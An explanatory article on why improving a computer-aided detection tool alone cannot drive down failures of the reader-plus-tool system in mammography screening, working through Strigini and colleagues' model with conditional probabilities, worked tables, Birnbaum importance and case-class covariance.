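# Why improving the machine alone cannot make a human-machine system arbitrarily reliable

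## What is a human-machine system, and when does it fail?

A human-machine system is a person and a machine working on the same task, such as a pilot with an autopilot, a bank teller with a terminal, or a doctor with a diagnostic program. The result depends on both, and on what happens when either one fails. Reliability engineers, who estimate how often systems fail, therefore treat the person as a component too.

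In many of these systems the machine only advises and the person decides. A better machine can make such a system more reliable, but only up to a limit. People sometimes decide wrongly even when the machine is right, and if they keep reacting to the machine as before, no improvement to it will remove those errors. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) derived this limit in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, while studying a computer aid for reading breast X-rays. They treated the aid and its user much as an engineer treats a computer and its backup, as two imperfect components that can each catch some of the other's mistakes.

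### The mammogram, the tool and the reader

A mammogram is a set of X-ray images of a woman's breasts. Screening programmes take mammograms of many women, nearly all of them healthy. A specialist called a "reader", usually a radiologist, examines each mammogram and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Readers examine hundreds of images a week, as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes. Many programmes, including Germany's, have two radiologists read every mammogram independently. Strigini and colleagues modelled a simpler system, with one reader and one machine.

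Reading a mammogram involves noticing features that might indicate cancer and then judging whether they probably do. Computer-aided detection tools help with the noticing. They run pattern-recognition software on a digitised version of the film and put marks, or "prompts", on a copy of the image where the reader ought to look. The market leader in the early 2000s was the ImageChecker M1000, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in June 1998. The FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record describes its purpose as drawing the radiologist's attention to regions of the image after the initial reading, so that the radiologist overlooks less.

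*Computer Aided Detection*, a handbook chapter by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues in the same London group, describes the typical procedure. The reader interprets the mammogram as usual, then activates the tool, checks whether any of its prompts falls on something overlooked, and revises the first judgement if needed. The tool gives no diagnosis. A prompt only marks a place to look, and the lack of one officially means nothing. The device's label warned users not to drop a finding because the tool had left it unmarked. The manufacturer also showed the prompts on low-resolution copies, which reinforced the message that nobody should diagnose from them. The current US rule for this class of device, which AGORA's *§ 892.2070 Medical image analyzer* reproduces, still excludes recommending a diagnosis. Other modern software does more than prompt. The European Society of Breast Imaging's recommendations,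 *ESR Essentials*, include an example in which the computer outlines a cancer and scores how suspicious it looks.

A prompt can help an expert in two ways. The first is repetition. Attention lapses at random, so a reader is less likely to miss a feature in two looks than in one. The second is what engineers call diversity, which here means that a reader and an algorithm tend to go wrong on different cases. Strigini and colleagues point out that an algorithm especially good at the cancers readers find hardest could be very useful even if it did much worse on most others.

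The machine's prompts go only to the reader, who decides whether to recall the patient. The patient goes home if the reader dismisses a correct prompt, and comes back for tests if the reader spots a cancer that the machine didn't mark. The reader's decision is the output of the whole system, so the system fails exactly when the reader decides wrongly.

### What counts as a failure

Both the machine and the system can produce false negatives (misses) and false positives (false alarms). The system produces a false negative when it fails to recall a patient with cancer, and a false positive when it recalls a healthy one. The machine's errors are harder to define because it marks areas and does not decide whether to recall patients. *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005) counts the machine as succeeding on a patient with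 cancer if it prompts the area where the cancer is, however many other areas it also prompts. The machine fails if it places no prompt or if all its prompts fall elsewhere. On a healthy patient, any prompt is a false positive. By this definition, the ImageChecker produced false positives very often; in one study it averaged about two prompts per case.

The definition for the system is coarser because it ignores the reader's reasons. If a reader overlooks the tumour but recalls the patient because of a harmless shadow nearby, that counts as a success. In the handbook chapter, Alberdi and colleagues report that about 13.5% of the recalls of cancer patients in one experiment were based on features that were not cancer.

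From here on, the derivations cover only false negatives, so every case is a patient with cancer and "failure" means a missed cancer. False negatives are the more serious error in screening, although false recalls also cause needless biopsies, distress and cost. The same equations describe false positives, with different numbers. Considering only false negatives leaves out the trade-off between the two errors, since a designer can nearly always reduce misses by accepting more false alarms. For example, a useless tool that marked every square centimetre of every film would never miss a cancer.

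A component can "fail" here without anything having broken. The model counts a missed cancer as a machine failure whether the cause was a programming bug or a shape in dense tissue that no pattern-matching algorithm could have picked out. Likewise, a reader who sends a cancer patient home has failed, even if that was the best decision the film allowed. Readers may miss well over 10% of the cancers on the films they examine, and this broad definition of failure partly explains why such rates look strange to engineers used to aircraft parts.

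### Counting failures

Suppose a reader who can see the machine's prompts examines the mammograms of 100 patients with cancer. Someone who knows where the cancers were then sorts the cases by whether the machine marked the cancer and whether the reader recalled the patient. The counts below are illustrative, but they are close to the proportions Alberdi and colleagues found in an experiment with 50 readers.

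| | Reader recalled the patient | Reader did not recall the patient | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine marked the cancer | 66 | 9 | 75 |
| Machine did not mark the cancer | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Total | 76 | 24 | 100 |

The reader missed 24 cancers out of 100, so the probability of system failure is 0.24. The reader rarely missed a cancer that the machine had marked, but missed more than half of those it had not marked.

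Conditional probability is the tool for describing one row at a time. The probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is the share of the B cases in which A also happens:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

Let A be "the reader fails" and B "the machine succeeds". Both happen in 9 cases out of 100, and B happens in 75 out of 100, so P(A | B), the probability that the reader fails given a correct mark, is 0.09 / 0.75, or 0.12. It is easy to divide by the wrong total and get a different quantity. Nine out of 100 is the probability that the machine succeeds and the reader then fails, and nine out of 24 is the share of the missed cancers that the machine had marked.

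Three numbers describe the whole table:

- m is the probability that the machine fails on a case, here 25/100 = 0.25. The 2003 paper writes it PMf.
- r is the probability that the reader fails when the machine has succeeded, here 9/75 = 0.12. The paper writes it PHf|Ms.
- q is the probability that the reader fails when the machine has failed, here 15/25 = 0.60. The paper writes it PHf|Mf.

To get back to the system, weight each row by its size. The machine either succeeds or fails on every case, so the two rows together cover everything without overlap, and the law of total probability gives

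P(system failure) = r × (1 − m) + q × m

With the numbers from the table, this is 0.12 × 0.75 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.09 + 0.15 = 0.24, as it must be. So far this is only arithmetic, and it holds for any table of this kind, however the readers interpret the prompts.

The number that will matter most is r, the chance that an expert misses a cancer the tool has marked. This can happen because the tool marks so many harmless things that readers learn to dismiss its marks. Alberdi and colleagues found that some of the prompts readers dismissed as false were correct. The reader may have looked at the tumour and judged it benign.

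Both r and q describe a reader who can see the machine's output, so neither measures how well the reader would do alone. A reader who sees a film with no prompts may behave differently from one who never had a tool. The gap between 0.12 and 0.60 also doesn't prove that missing prompts misled anyone. Some cancers are so faint that both the reader and the algorithm miss them, and these would be concentrated in the bottom row even if the reader ignored the machine.

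In the table, the machine and the reader do not fail independently, since they both fail on fifteen patients. If their failures were independent, the reader would miss 24% of the cancers in each row, and both would fail on 0.25 × 0.24 = 0.06 of the cases, or six patients.

Strigini and colleagues began with a model closer to the tool's instructions, in which the reader and the machine search the film in parallel and the reader then classifies whatever either of them noticed. The system fails if both overlook the cancer or if the reader misclassifies it. They abandoned this model, although it would have let them combine the machine's error rates with reader error rates from the plentiful data on reading without a tool. The tool may change how readers search and judge, and readers may treat a prompted feature differently from one they found unaided. The separate error rates are also very hard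 to measure, because nobody can observe when noticing ends and judging begins. The model with m, r and q needs no assumptions about these steps, since r and q cover the reader's noticing and judging together, but both have to be measured with the tool in use.

### Testing the whole or modelling the parts

Medical researchers usually evaluate a product by comparing results with and without it, without examining how it works internally. Engineers call this a black-box test. For detection tools, the FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) recommends studies in which a group of readers interprets a set of cases both with and without the tool, or a field trial where one is practical.

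A recent example is the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomised women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that, among the first 80,033 women, AI-supported reading found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 screened and standard reading found 5.1, a difference just short of statistical significance. In later results, given in the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, the figures were 6.4 and 5.0, with 44% less reading work. More such tests are coming, including a major new British trial of an AI tool for radiologists, which Euronews' *Can AI help detect breast cancer faster?* (2026) reported on in November.

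A result like MASAI's is what a health service wants when deciding whether to buy that system, but it does not separate the contributions of the parts. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the software in MASAI sent high-risk examinations to two readers and the rest to one, and also gave those readers decision support. The totals alone cannot show how much of the gain came from the sorting, how much from better marks, and how much from the way readers used them.

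Strigini and colleagues wanted a "clear-box" model, which expresses the system's failure probability in terms of its components' failure probabilities, partly because trials are artificial. Fewer than 1% of screened women have cancer, but a third of the cases in the experiment with 50 readers were cancers (60 of 180). Using a realistic proportion would have been impractical. At five detected cancers per 1,000 women, finding 60 would take about 12,000 mammograms, and the 50 readers would have to make 600,000 readings instead of 9,000. But readers may behave differently when they see a cancer every few minutes rather than every few days, and the FDA warns that enriching the sample with cancers "will likely alter reader performance".

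A component model does not solve that problem, but it shows where the problem enters the calculation. The formula covers only cancer patients, so it does not include the rarity of cancer directly. Rarity can affect the result only by changing how readers behave, and therefore r and q. An analyst can try a range of plausible values for both and see how much the result changes. The mix of easy and difficult cancers may also differ between trial and clinic, which requires a separate adjustment.

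The other reason was that designers need predictions about machines that do not exist yet. Software changes faster than trials finish. MASAI used version 1.7 of the program Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with version 2.1, with no reader involved. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, against 87.1% for the older one. The two did about equally well on cancers that surfaced between screening rounds. The trial of the old version is not enough on its own to predict what the new one would do for a screening programme.

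Regulators face the same difficulty. In companion guidance, the FDA calls the reader "an integral part of the diagnostic process", but says a manufacturer may not need a new reader study for a modified tool. To qualify, the new version must do better than the old when tested alone, for instance by finding more abnormalities without more false marks, and its marks must stay reasonably consistent with the old ones in location and extent. This approach uses evidence about the tool alone to judge how the reader and tool will perform together, which assumes that readers will react to the new marks much as they did to the old.

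On the same assumption, the formula can also forecast the effect of improving the machine. Suppose the designers of the machine in the table expect to reduce m from 0.25 to 0.10, and r and q do not change. The system would then fail with probability 0.12 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.168. A 60% reduction in the machine's misses would therefore reduce the system's failures by 30%.

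## Why does a perfect machine still leave failures?

The simplest way to predict how a person and a machine will do together is to multiply their error rates. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) does this for laboratory safety. An earlier benchmark had rated AI models unsafe for laboratory work because none exceeded 70% accuracy in identifying hazards. Radpour objects that the benchmark leaves out the researcher working beside the AI. If the researcher misses 20% of hazards and the AI misses 40%, the two together should miss only 8% (0.20 × 0.40). A tired researcher on a night shift might miss half of all hazards, and an AI that misses 30% would bring that down to 15%.

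Let u be the probability that the reader fails when working alone. The calculation is then

P(system failure) = u × m

and it puts no limit on what a better machine can do. Halving m halves the failures, and a perfect machine eliminates them.

The multiplication is correct if the person and the AI fail independently, and if every hazard that either of them spots is dealt with. Radpour concedes that the gain depends on their errors being weakly correlated and on the person acting on the AI's prompt.

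Human and machine errors are often not independent. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, had people and AI models answer the same 3,957 questions, on matters such as factual accuracy and unsafe behaviour by AI agents. Panels of three people were wrong on 37.5% of the questions and the model Sonnet on 34.7%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 13% of the questions, but both were wrong on 22%.

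With overlap like this, multiplying the two miss rates underestimates the failure rate, but the overlap doesn't create a floor. Suppose the AI misses every hazard that the researcher misses, plus some others. The AI then adds nothing, and 20% of hazards get through. If that AI became perfect, it would catch every hazard, and failures would drop to zero. The floor must come from the other condition not holding, which is that one of them noticing a hazard is enough to stop it.

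*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) uses the name "Diagnostic Alertness" for the rule that the final diagnosis is positive if either the human or the AI judges it positive. People do not reliably follow the advice they receive. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reanalysed answers from 1,621 people on two sentiment-classification tasks and a logical reasoning test, where an AI offered an answer and an explanation but no conversation. People with the AI achieved only 21–38% of the gain they would have had if the final answer were right whenever either the person or the AI was right. They did not follow some correct advice, and on every question the AI got wrong they did worse than people working alone.

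### Noticing and then judging

The mammography tool could not work by Diagnostic Alertness because it prompts so often that a clinic recalling every woman with a prompt would recall nearly everyone. Somebody has to judge the prompts, and Strigini and colleagues' first model, the parallel one, leaves that to the person reading the mammogram.

Let h be the probability that the reader overlooks the cancer, and c the probability that the reader misclassifies a cancer that at least one of them has noticed. Both overlook it with probability m × h. In the remaining cases, a share 1 − m × h of the total, somebody has noticed it and the reader then gets it wrong with probability c. Adding the two routes to failure gives

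P(system failure) = m × h + c × (1 − m × h)

If h = 0.20 and m = 0.40, as in Radpour's example, and c = 0.10, the reader and the machine both overlook the same 8% of the cancers. The reader misjudges a tenth of the other 92%, so the system fails on 17.2%. With a perfect machine, m = 0, both terms containing m × h vanish, and P = c = 0.10. The remaining failures are cancers that the machine points out and the reader dismisses.

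The product m × h again assumes independence, this time between the machine's misses and the reader's. Strigini and colleagues add a covariance term to allow for cancers that are hard for both. The covariance is positive if the machine tends to miss what the reader misses, and negative if each tends to find what the other misses. A perfect machine misses nothing, so the covariance is zero and the floor c is the same with or without the term.

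The floor already appears in a model that assumes readers follow the tool's instructions and examine the film before they look at the prompts. But Strigini and colleagues point out that looking at both together is faster and saves more labour, and that some trials seem to have assumed this procedure. A clinic can ask readers to follow the intended order, but nothing in the set-up forces them to, and they may switch to looking at both together without noticing. The prompts could then influence the whole reading. One remedy, which Strigini and colleagues think may be desirable, would be to design the procedure so that the model's assumptions hold.

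In the parallel model, a missing prompt changes nothing, so readers should do exactly as well when the machine fails as they would without it. In Shi and colleagues' study, panels without help correctly answered 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, while panels that saw three candidate answers from Sonnet correctly answered 20.6%. On the questions Sonnet got right, the panels that saw its answers did 7.3 percentage points better than those without help. This was not a randomised comparison, and it sorts the questions by Sonnet's own separate answers, not by the advice each person saw. Still, the drop on the questions Sonnet got wrong is hard to reconcile with a model in which a wrong machine leaves readers unaffected.

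A reader can also do better than usual when the machine fails. In another dataset that Riedl and Weidmann analysed, 667 people answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. They improved even on questions that the language model could not solve by itself. A usable model of the human-machine system has to allow for this as well as for readers who do worse.

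### The straight line

The model with m, r and q, which Strigini and colleagues call sequential, allows for both. Any effect of the machine on the reader is already counted in r, the reader's failure rate when the machine is right, and q, the rate when it is wrong. The weighted sum of the two can be rearranged in three steps:

P(system failure) = r × (1 − m) + q × m

= r − r × m + q × m

= r + m × (q − r)

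= r + m × t, where t = q − r

With r and t fixed, this equation describes a straight line. The horizontal axis is the machine's failure probability m, from 0 to 1, and the vertical axis is the system's failure probability. The line starts at height r on the left, where the machine never fails, and ends at height q on the right, where it always fails. Its slope is t. Improving the machine moves the system left along the line towards r, so if t is positive, the system's failure probability cannot fall below r.

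The models above and some cruder ways of using a machine all give lines of this kind. The table covers patients with cancer and assumes that the reader and machine err independently. Again, u is the probability that the reader fails when working alone. The first four rows are rules that Campagner and colleagues define.

| How the final decision depends on the machine | r | q | Failures left by a perfect machine |
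|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the machine | u | u | u |
| Always follow the machine | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recall if either finds cancer | 0 | u | 0 |
| Recall only if both find cancer | u | 1 | u |
| Parallel model | c | u | c |

The third row shows Radpour's multiplication. Only two of the five rows reach zero, and in both the reader never overrules a correct machine.

If r = 0.14 and q = 0.50, then t = 0.36. The reader misses 14% of the cancers the machine has marked and half of those it has not marked. The next table shows what happens to 1,000 patients with cancer as the machine improves.

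| m | Missed although marked | Missed and unmarked | All missed | P(system failure) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 126 | 50 | 176 | 0.176 |
| 0.05 | 133 | 25 | 158 | 0.158 |
| 0.01 | 138.6 | 5 | 143.6 | 0.1436 |
| 0 | 140 | 0 | 140 | 0.14 |

Cutting the machine's failure rate from 0.10 to 0.01 removes about 18% of the system's failures, whereas we would expect a 90% reduction if we multiplied the error rates. Cutting the machine's rate from 0.01 to zero saves fewer than four more patients in a thousand.

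The second column goes up as the machine gets better. The original machine left 100 cancers unmarked, and the reader missed 50 of them. A perfect machine marks all 100, but the reader dismisses 14 of those marks, so the reader catches 36 more cancers, not 50, which is why the slope is q − r and not q. The other 126 missed cancers already had a correct mark, so better marking cannot prevent those misses.

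### What the argument needs

Written out, the argument for the bound has three premises:

1. The reader makes the final decision, so a reader failure is a system failure.
2. The reader sometimes fails when the machine has succeeded: r is above zero.
3. Improving the machine changes m but leaves r and q as they were.

If all three hold and t is positive, the system's failure probability is r + m × t, which cannot fall below r.

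The bound applies only when the reader makes the final decision. If a clinic let the machine decide, a perfect machine would make no errors, and even an imperfect one could make fewer than the pair. The pair fails more often than the machine alone when the correct outputs that the reader fails to use, r × (1 − m), outnumber the wrong ones that the reader corrects, (1 − q) × m. With r = 0.14 and q = 0.50, that happens once m is below about 0.22. Any r above zero gives such a threshold, so a machine that keeps improving will eventually do better alone than with a reader whose habits stay the same. This comparison ignores false alarms, and it is hypothetical for the mammography tool, which makes no decisions.

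The value of r is above zero in all seven clinical datasets that Campagner and colleagues collected. In each, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's diagnosis, and then gave a final one. Campagner and colleagues published the number of cases for each combination of right and wrong answers, which is enough to calculate m, r, q and t. A "failure" here is any wrong final diagnosis, including a false alarm.

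| Task | m | r | q | t | Final error rate | Share of errors a perfect AI would remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee lesions on MRI | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 12% |
| Heartbeat patterns on ECG | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 48% |
| Spinal fractures on X-ray | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 5% |
| Bleeding risk on endoscopy | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 26% |
| Inflammation on capsule endoscopy | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.20 | 49% |
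| Ulcerative colitis on endoscopy | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 34% |
| Colorectal lesions on endoscopy | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 72% |

If r did not change, as the last column assumes, a perfect AI would remove nearly three quarters of the errors in the colorectal study but only an eighth of those in the knee study, although the two AIs were of broadly similar quality. The bound therefore matters far more in some tasks than in others. Clinicians who stuck to a wrong first answer made 1,944 of the 2,222 wrong decisions that followed a correct AI diagnosis, which are the failures behind r. In four of the studies (knee, ECG, bleeding and capsule endoscopy), the final decisions were less accurate than the AI's own. Five of the seven AIs were simulated, so these figures are better evidence of how clinicians react to advice than of how good the advice usually is.

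The third premise, that r and q stay constant as the machine improves, is the most open to doubt, since readers may adapt to a better machine. But the equation gives a prediction only if we assume this premise.

### Is the equation a tautology?

P = r + m × t follows from the definitions of its terms, so no experiment could refute it. It may therefore seem uninformative about the world.

The complaint is right about the equation, but a forecast made with the equation can still be wrong. Distance always equals average speed multiplied by time, yet a driver who uses this to predict an arrival time can be wrong because the speed may change. Similarly, anyone who measures r and q with today's machine and uses them to forecast the results of next year's machine is assuming that r and q will stay the same. An experiment can show whether that assumption is false.

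Suppose that readers miss 14% of the cancers a machine marks (r = 0.14) and 50% of those it doesn't (q = 0.50), and that a clinic replaces this machine, which fails on 10% of cases, with one that fails on 5%. The forecast probability of system failure with the new machine is 0.158. If the clinic then measures 0.18, the equation still holds, but the readers have changed. They may now miss 16.3% of marked cancers, or 94% of unmarked cancers, or something in between. The clinic can't tell which from the total, so it would have to measure r and q again separately.

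The floor depends on weaker assumptions than the whole line does. As m approaches zero, so does q × m, and the system's failure probability approaches the value r has with the perfect machine in use. Even a large change in q would therefore not affect the floor. A change in r would move the floor but not remove it, and this holds even if r changes because the newly marked cancers are harder to judge than the old ones.

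### The slope as a measure of importance

Reliability engineers had a use for the quantity t long before anyone applied it to readers of mammograms. In 1969 the mathematician Z. W. Birnbaum proposed a way to rank the components of a system by how much depends on each. Miziuła and Navarro, in *Birnbaum importance measure for reliability systems with dependent components*, give Birnbaum's original definition: the probability that the system works given that the component works, minus the probability that the system works given that the component fails. For the machine in a reader-machine system, this is

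(1 − r) − (1 − q) = q − r = t

Strigini and colleagues therefore call t an "importance index". They also suggest the more cautious name "coherence index", because r and q can differ even if the machine did not influence the reader.

When components fail independently, Birnbaum's measure is also the rate at which the system's reliability rises with the component's. Hellmich (2016) notes in *Component Importance Based on Dependence Measures* that it does not depend on how reliable the component already is, and that it is the measure to prefer when deciding which component to spend money on. The "improvement potential" is the gain from making the component perfect, which for the machine is m × t. In the example with t = 0.36, each percentage point taken off m adds 0.36 of a point to the system's reliability, whether m is 0.10 or 0.01. The improvement potential, however, falls from 0.036 to 0.0036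 between those two values of m, so a designer who looked only at t would not see how little the system could still gain from a better machine.

Reader and machine are not independent, because the reader looks at the machine's output before deciding. Miziuła and Navarro show that for dependent components the difference between the two conditional probabilities and the slope can be different numbers. The same thing happens here if r and q vary with m. Differentiating r × (1 − m) + q × m then gives

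slope = t + (1 − m) × (change in r per unit of m) + m × (change in q per unit of m)

The third premise sets the last two terms to zero, so the slope is t. For a good machine, m is close to zero and 1 − m is close to one, so a shift in r changes the slope much more than an equal shift in q. At m = 0.10, the effect is nine times as large.

### When the line is flat or slopes the other way

If t is zero, the line is flat and the system fails equally often whatever the machine does. Strigini and colleagues describe how this can happen when readers stop trusting the tool and ignore it completely. Even then, they may do worse than they would without it, because the prompts could still distract them.

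A tool may be useful even if the line is flat. In the spinal X-ray study, t was only 0.03, which is within chance of zero given that the AI was wrong in just 64 of the 288 judgements. Yet the clinicians' error rate fell from 21% before they saw the AI's diagnosis to 12% afterwards, and they improved almost as much when the AI was wrong as when it was right. A second look at the image could explain this, as could something else about the procedure. A more accurate AI would have added little, but removing the AI step might have raised the error rate considerably.

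A large t does not mean that having the machine helps much, because r and q both describe a reader working with the machine. If r = 0.14 and q = 0.50, as before, and the reader would miss 20% of cancers without any tool, a perfect machine lowers the failure probability by 0.06, not by 0.36. A machine that fails on more than one case in six makes the reader worse than no machine, because r + m × t then exceeds 0.20.

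The slope can also be negative, meaning the reader fails more often when the machine succeeds. This could happen if a reader has learned that most prompts are false, so dismisses them quickly but carefully searches films without prompts. Suppose r is 0.30 and q is 0.20. The system fails on 26% of cases with a machine that fails on 40%, on 29% with a machine that fails on 10%, and on 30% with a perfect machine. Improving the machine raises the system's failure rate, which is lowest, at 20%, when the machine always fails. In general, the lower bound on the system's failure rate over all possible machines is the smaller of r and q. None of the seven clinical datasets has a negative slope.

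Engineers usually exclude such behaviour by assuming that a system is "coherent" (a term unrelated to the coherence index), meaning among other things that a component failure can never improve matters. *Birnbaum's Measure of Component Importance for Noncoherent Systems* (Andrews and Beeson, 2003) extends Birnbaum's measure to systems that break this rule. One example is a gas detection system that should shut down a process, cut the power and alert the operator with a lamp and siren. Andrews and Beeson analyse the case in which the operator gets the alert but the shutdown and the power cut both fail, which can only happen if the lamp and siren work. They advise reducing the likelihood of the conditions under which a working component does harm, rather than making the lamp less reliable. For a reader who dismisses good prompts, that means changing how the reader treats prompts.

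A better machine can make things worse even without a negative slope. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which a more capable AI can lower accuracy because the person double-counts evidence that they share with the AI.

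## What changes when some cases are harder than others?

The straight line uses one value each of m, r and q for all patients with cancer, but some cancers are harder to find than others. Almost any reader or algorithm can find a dense lump in fatty tissue, but a reader and an algorithm can both miss a slight distortion in dense tissue. Strigini and colleagues therefore let all three quantities depend on the case. A lower bound remains, but some improvements to the machine turn out to be worth far more than others.

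### A line for each class of cases

Let m(x), r(x) and q(x) be the values of m, r and q for case x. Every mammogram is different, so nobody could measure these values for each one. An analyst can instead sort the cases into classes whose members are similar enough to share the same m, r and q. Strigini and colleagues put two cases in the same class if they match in every respect that significantly affects their difficulty for the reader or the machine. In practice, the analyst has to rely on features that are easy to identify, such as breast tissue density.

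Let p(x) be the share of all cases in class x. Engineers call the set of these shares the demand profile. A demand is one occasion on which the system has to do its job, in this case one patient's films. The profile depends on where the system is used. Younger women tend to have denser breasts, so a clinic that screens many of them has a different profile from one that screens mostly older women, even if both have the same software and equally good radiologists.

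The earlier equation holds within each class. Averaging over the classes, with each weighted by its share, gives

P(system failure) = sum over x of p(x) × [r(x) + m(x) × t(x)], where t(x) = q(x) − r(x)

Each class now has its own straight line, with its own starting height and slope. A perfect machine has m(x) = 0 in every class, which leaves the sum of p(x) × r(x) over all classes. This sum is the lower bound for the whole population, provided no class has a negative slope. It depends on the demand profile as well as the readers, so the same readers can have different bounds in different clinics.

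### An example with two classes

Strigini and colleagues work through an example with two classes of cancer, "easy" and "difficult". The numbers are invented, but their orders of magnitude are realistic. "Field" means ordinary clinical use.

| Class | Share in trial | Share in field | m | q | r | t | P(system failure) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.143 |
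| Difficult | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.605 |

The last column applies the straight-line equation to each row. For easy cases it gives 0.14 + 0.07 × 0.04 = 0.1428, and for difficult ones 0.40 + 0.41 × 0.50 = 0.605. The overall failure rates are then

Trial: 0.8 × 0.1428 + 0.2 × 0.605 = 0.235

Field: 0.9 × 0.1428 + 0.1 × 0.605 = 0.189

The system fails a fifth less often in the field than in the trial, although the machine and the readers are the same. Someone who saw only the two totals might think the readers had improved with practice.

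This adjustment needs only the failure rate for each class, not separate values of m, r and q. But it assumes that each class has the same failure rate in the clinic as in the trial, which Strigini and colleagues warn will often be difficult to establish with confidence.

Predicting the effect of a better machine does require m, r and q. Suppose the designers can cut the machine's failure rate tenfold either on easy cases, from 0.07 to 0.007, or on difficult cases, from 0.41 to 0.041. The table compares these options with the original machine and with a perfect one.

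| Machine | P(system failure), trial | P(system failure), field | Field failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.235 | 0.189 | – |
| Ten times better on easy cases | 0.233 | 0.187 | 1% |
| Ten times better on difficult cases | 0.198 | 0.171 | 10% |
| Perfect on both | 0.192 | 0.166 | 12% |

With a perfect machine, the system's probability of failure in the field would be 0.9 × 0.14 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.166. A machine that never missed a cancer would prevent only 12% of the system's failures. The tenfold improvement on difficult cases achieves most of that reduction, even though only one cancer in ten is difficult.

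### Why the common cases are the wrong target

Improving the machine on easy cases seems like the obvious choice, because they make up nine tenths of the cancers in the field and the machine misses more of them than difficult ones. Here is what happens to 1,000 patients with cancer when the clinic uses the original machine.

| | Easy | Difficult | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
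| Cancers the machine does not mark | 63 | 41 | 104 |
| Unmarked cancers the reader misses | 11.3 | 36.9 | 48.2 |
| Marked cancers the reader misses | 117.2 | 23.6 | 140.8 |
| All cancers the reader misses | 128.5 | 60.5 | 189.0 |

More than two thirds of the missed cancers are easy ones, but the machine had already marked 117 of those 128.5, so better marking can't help with those 117. It also helps little with the other easy cancers, because readers find 82% of easy cancers without a mark and 86% with one. The tenfold improvement marks another 57 easy cancers and saves 57 × 0.04, or about 2.3 patients. The same improvement on difficult cases marks only 37 more cancers, but each new mark raises the chance of a recall by 50 percentage points, which saves about 18.5 patients.

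Reducing the machine's failure rate m(x) by one percentage point reduces the system's failure rate by p(x) × t(x) points, which is 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.036 for easy cases and 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.050 for difficult ones. Each point therefore makes more difference on the difficult cases, even though they are rarer. The machine also has more room to improve on them, because it fails on 41% of difficult cases and 7% of easy ones. A tenfold improvement on easy cases would reduce system failures more than the same improvement on difficult ones only if difficult cases made up less than about 1.3% of cancers.

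Strigini and colleagues leave cost out of their comparison, and a tenfold improvement could be far more expensive on difficult cases, since they are difficult for the machine too. But lowering m on those cases by only about a ninth, from 0.41 to 0.365, saves as many patients as the tenfold improvement on easy cases. This assumes that the better marking doesn't bring so many false prompts that readers start to treat the marks differently.

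Difficulty alone does not make a class of cases a good target. Suppose some cancers are so faint that readers miss 90% of them when the machine leaves them unmarked and dismiss 85% when it marks them. Then t is 0.05, and marking these cancers does hardly more good than marking easy ones. The machine's designers should look for classes that are reasonably common, that the machine often misses, and in which a correct mark often changes the reader's decision.

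Testing the machine alone would not reveal this. The improvement on easy cases lowers the machine's overall miss rate in the field from 10.4% to 4.7%, while the improvement on difficult cases lowers it only to 6.7%. A hospital that compared the two new versions by their miss rates would buy the one improved on easy cases, and its readers would miss about 16 more cancers per thousand than with the other version.

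### Why average figures are not enough

Suppose an analyst knows the averages of m, r and t in the field, but not their values in each class. The averages are

- m: 0.9 × 0.07 + 0.1 × 0.41 = 0.104
- r: 0.9 × 0.14 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.166
- t: 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.086

Putting these into the straight-line equation gives 0.166 + 0.104 × 0.086 = 0.175, but the true failure rate is 0.189. They differ because m and t are high on the same cases.

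Covariance measures this tendency. Let E[...] denote an average over the cases, weighted by the demand profile. The covariance of m and t is the average product of their distances from their own averages:

cov(m, t) = E[(m − E[m]) × (t − E[t])]

Multiplying out the brackets gives

cov(m, t) = E[m × t] − E[m] × E[t]

so the average of the product is the product of the averages plus the covariance. The system's failure probability is the average of r + m × t, which is therefore

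P(system failure) = E[r] + E[m] × E[t] + cov(m, t)

For easy cases, m is 0.034 below its average and t is 0.046 below. For difficult cases, m is 0.306 above and t is 0.414 above. The covariance is

0.9 × (−0.034) × (−0.046) + 0.1 × 0.306 × 0.414 = 0.014

and the three terms add up to the right answer:

0.166 + 0.009 + 0.014 = 0.189

The 0.166 is the lower bound. A perfect machine would remove the other 0.023, about 60% of which is the covariance term. Most of the possible improvement from a better machine is therefore due to the present one's tendency to fail on the cases where a correct mark matters most.

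Changing which cases the machine fails on is enough to change the result, even if it fails just as often. The next table varies the machine but keeps the same readers and field profile.

| m on easy cases | m on difficult cases | Average m | Covariance | P(system failure) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.104 | 0.014 | 0.189 |
| 0.104 | 0.104 | 0.104 | 0 | 0.175 |
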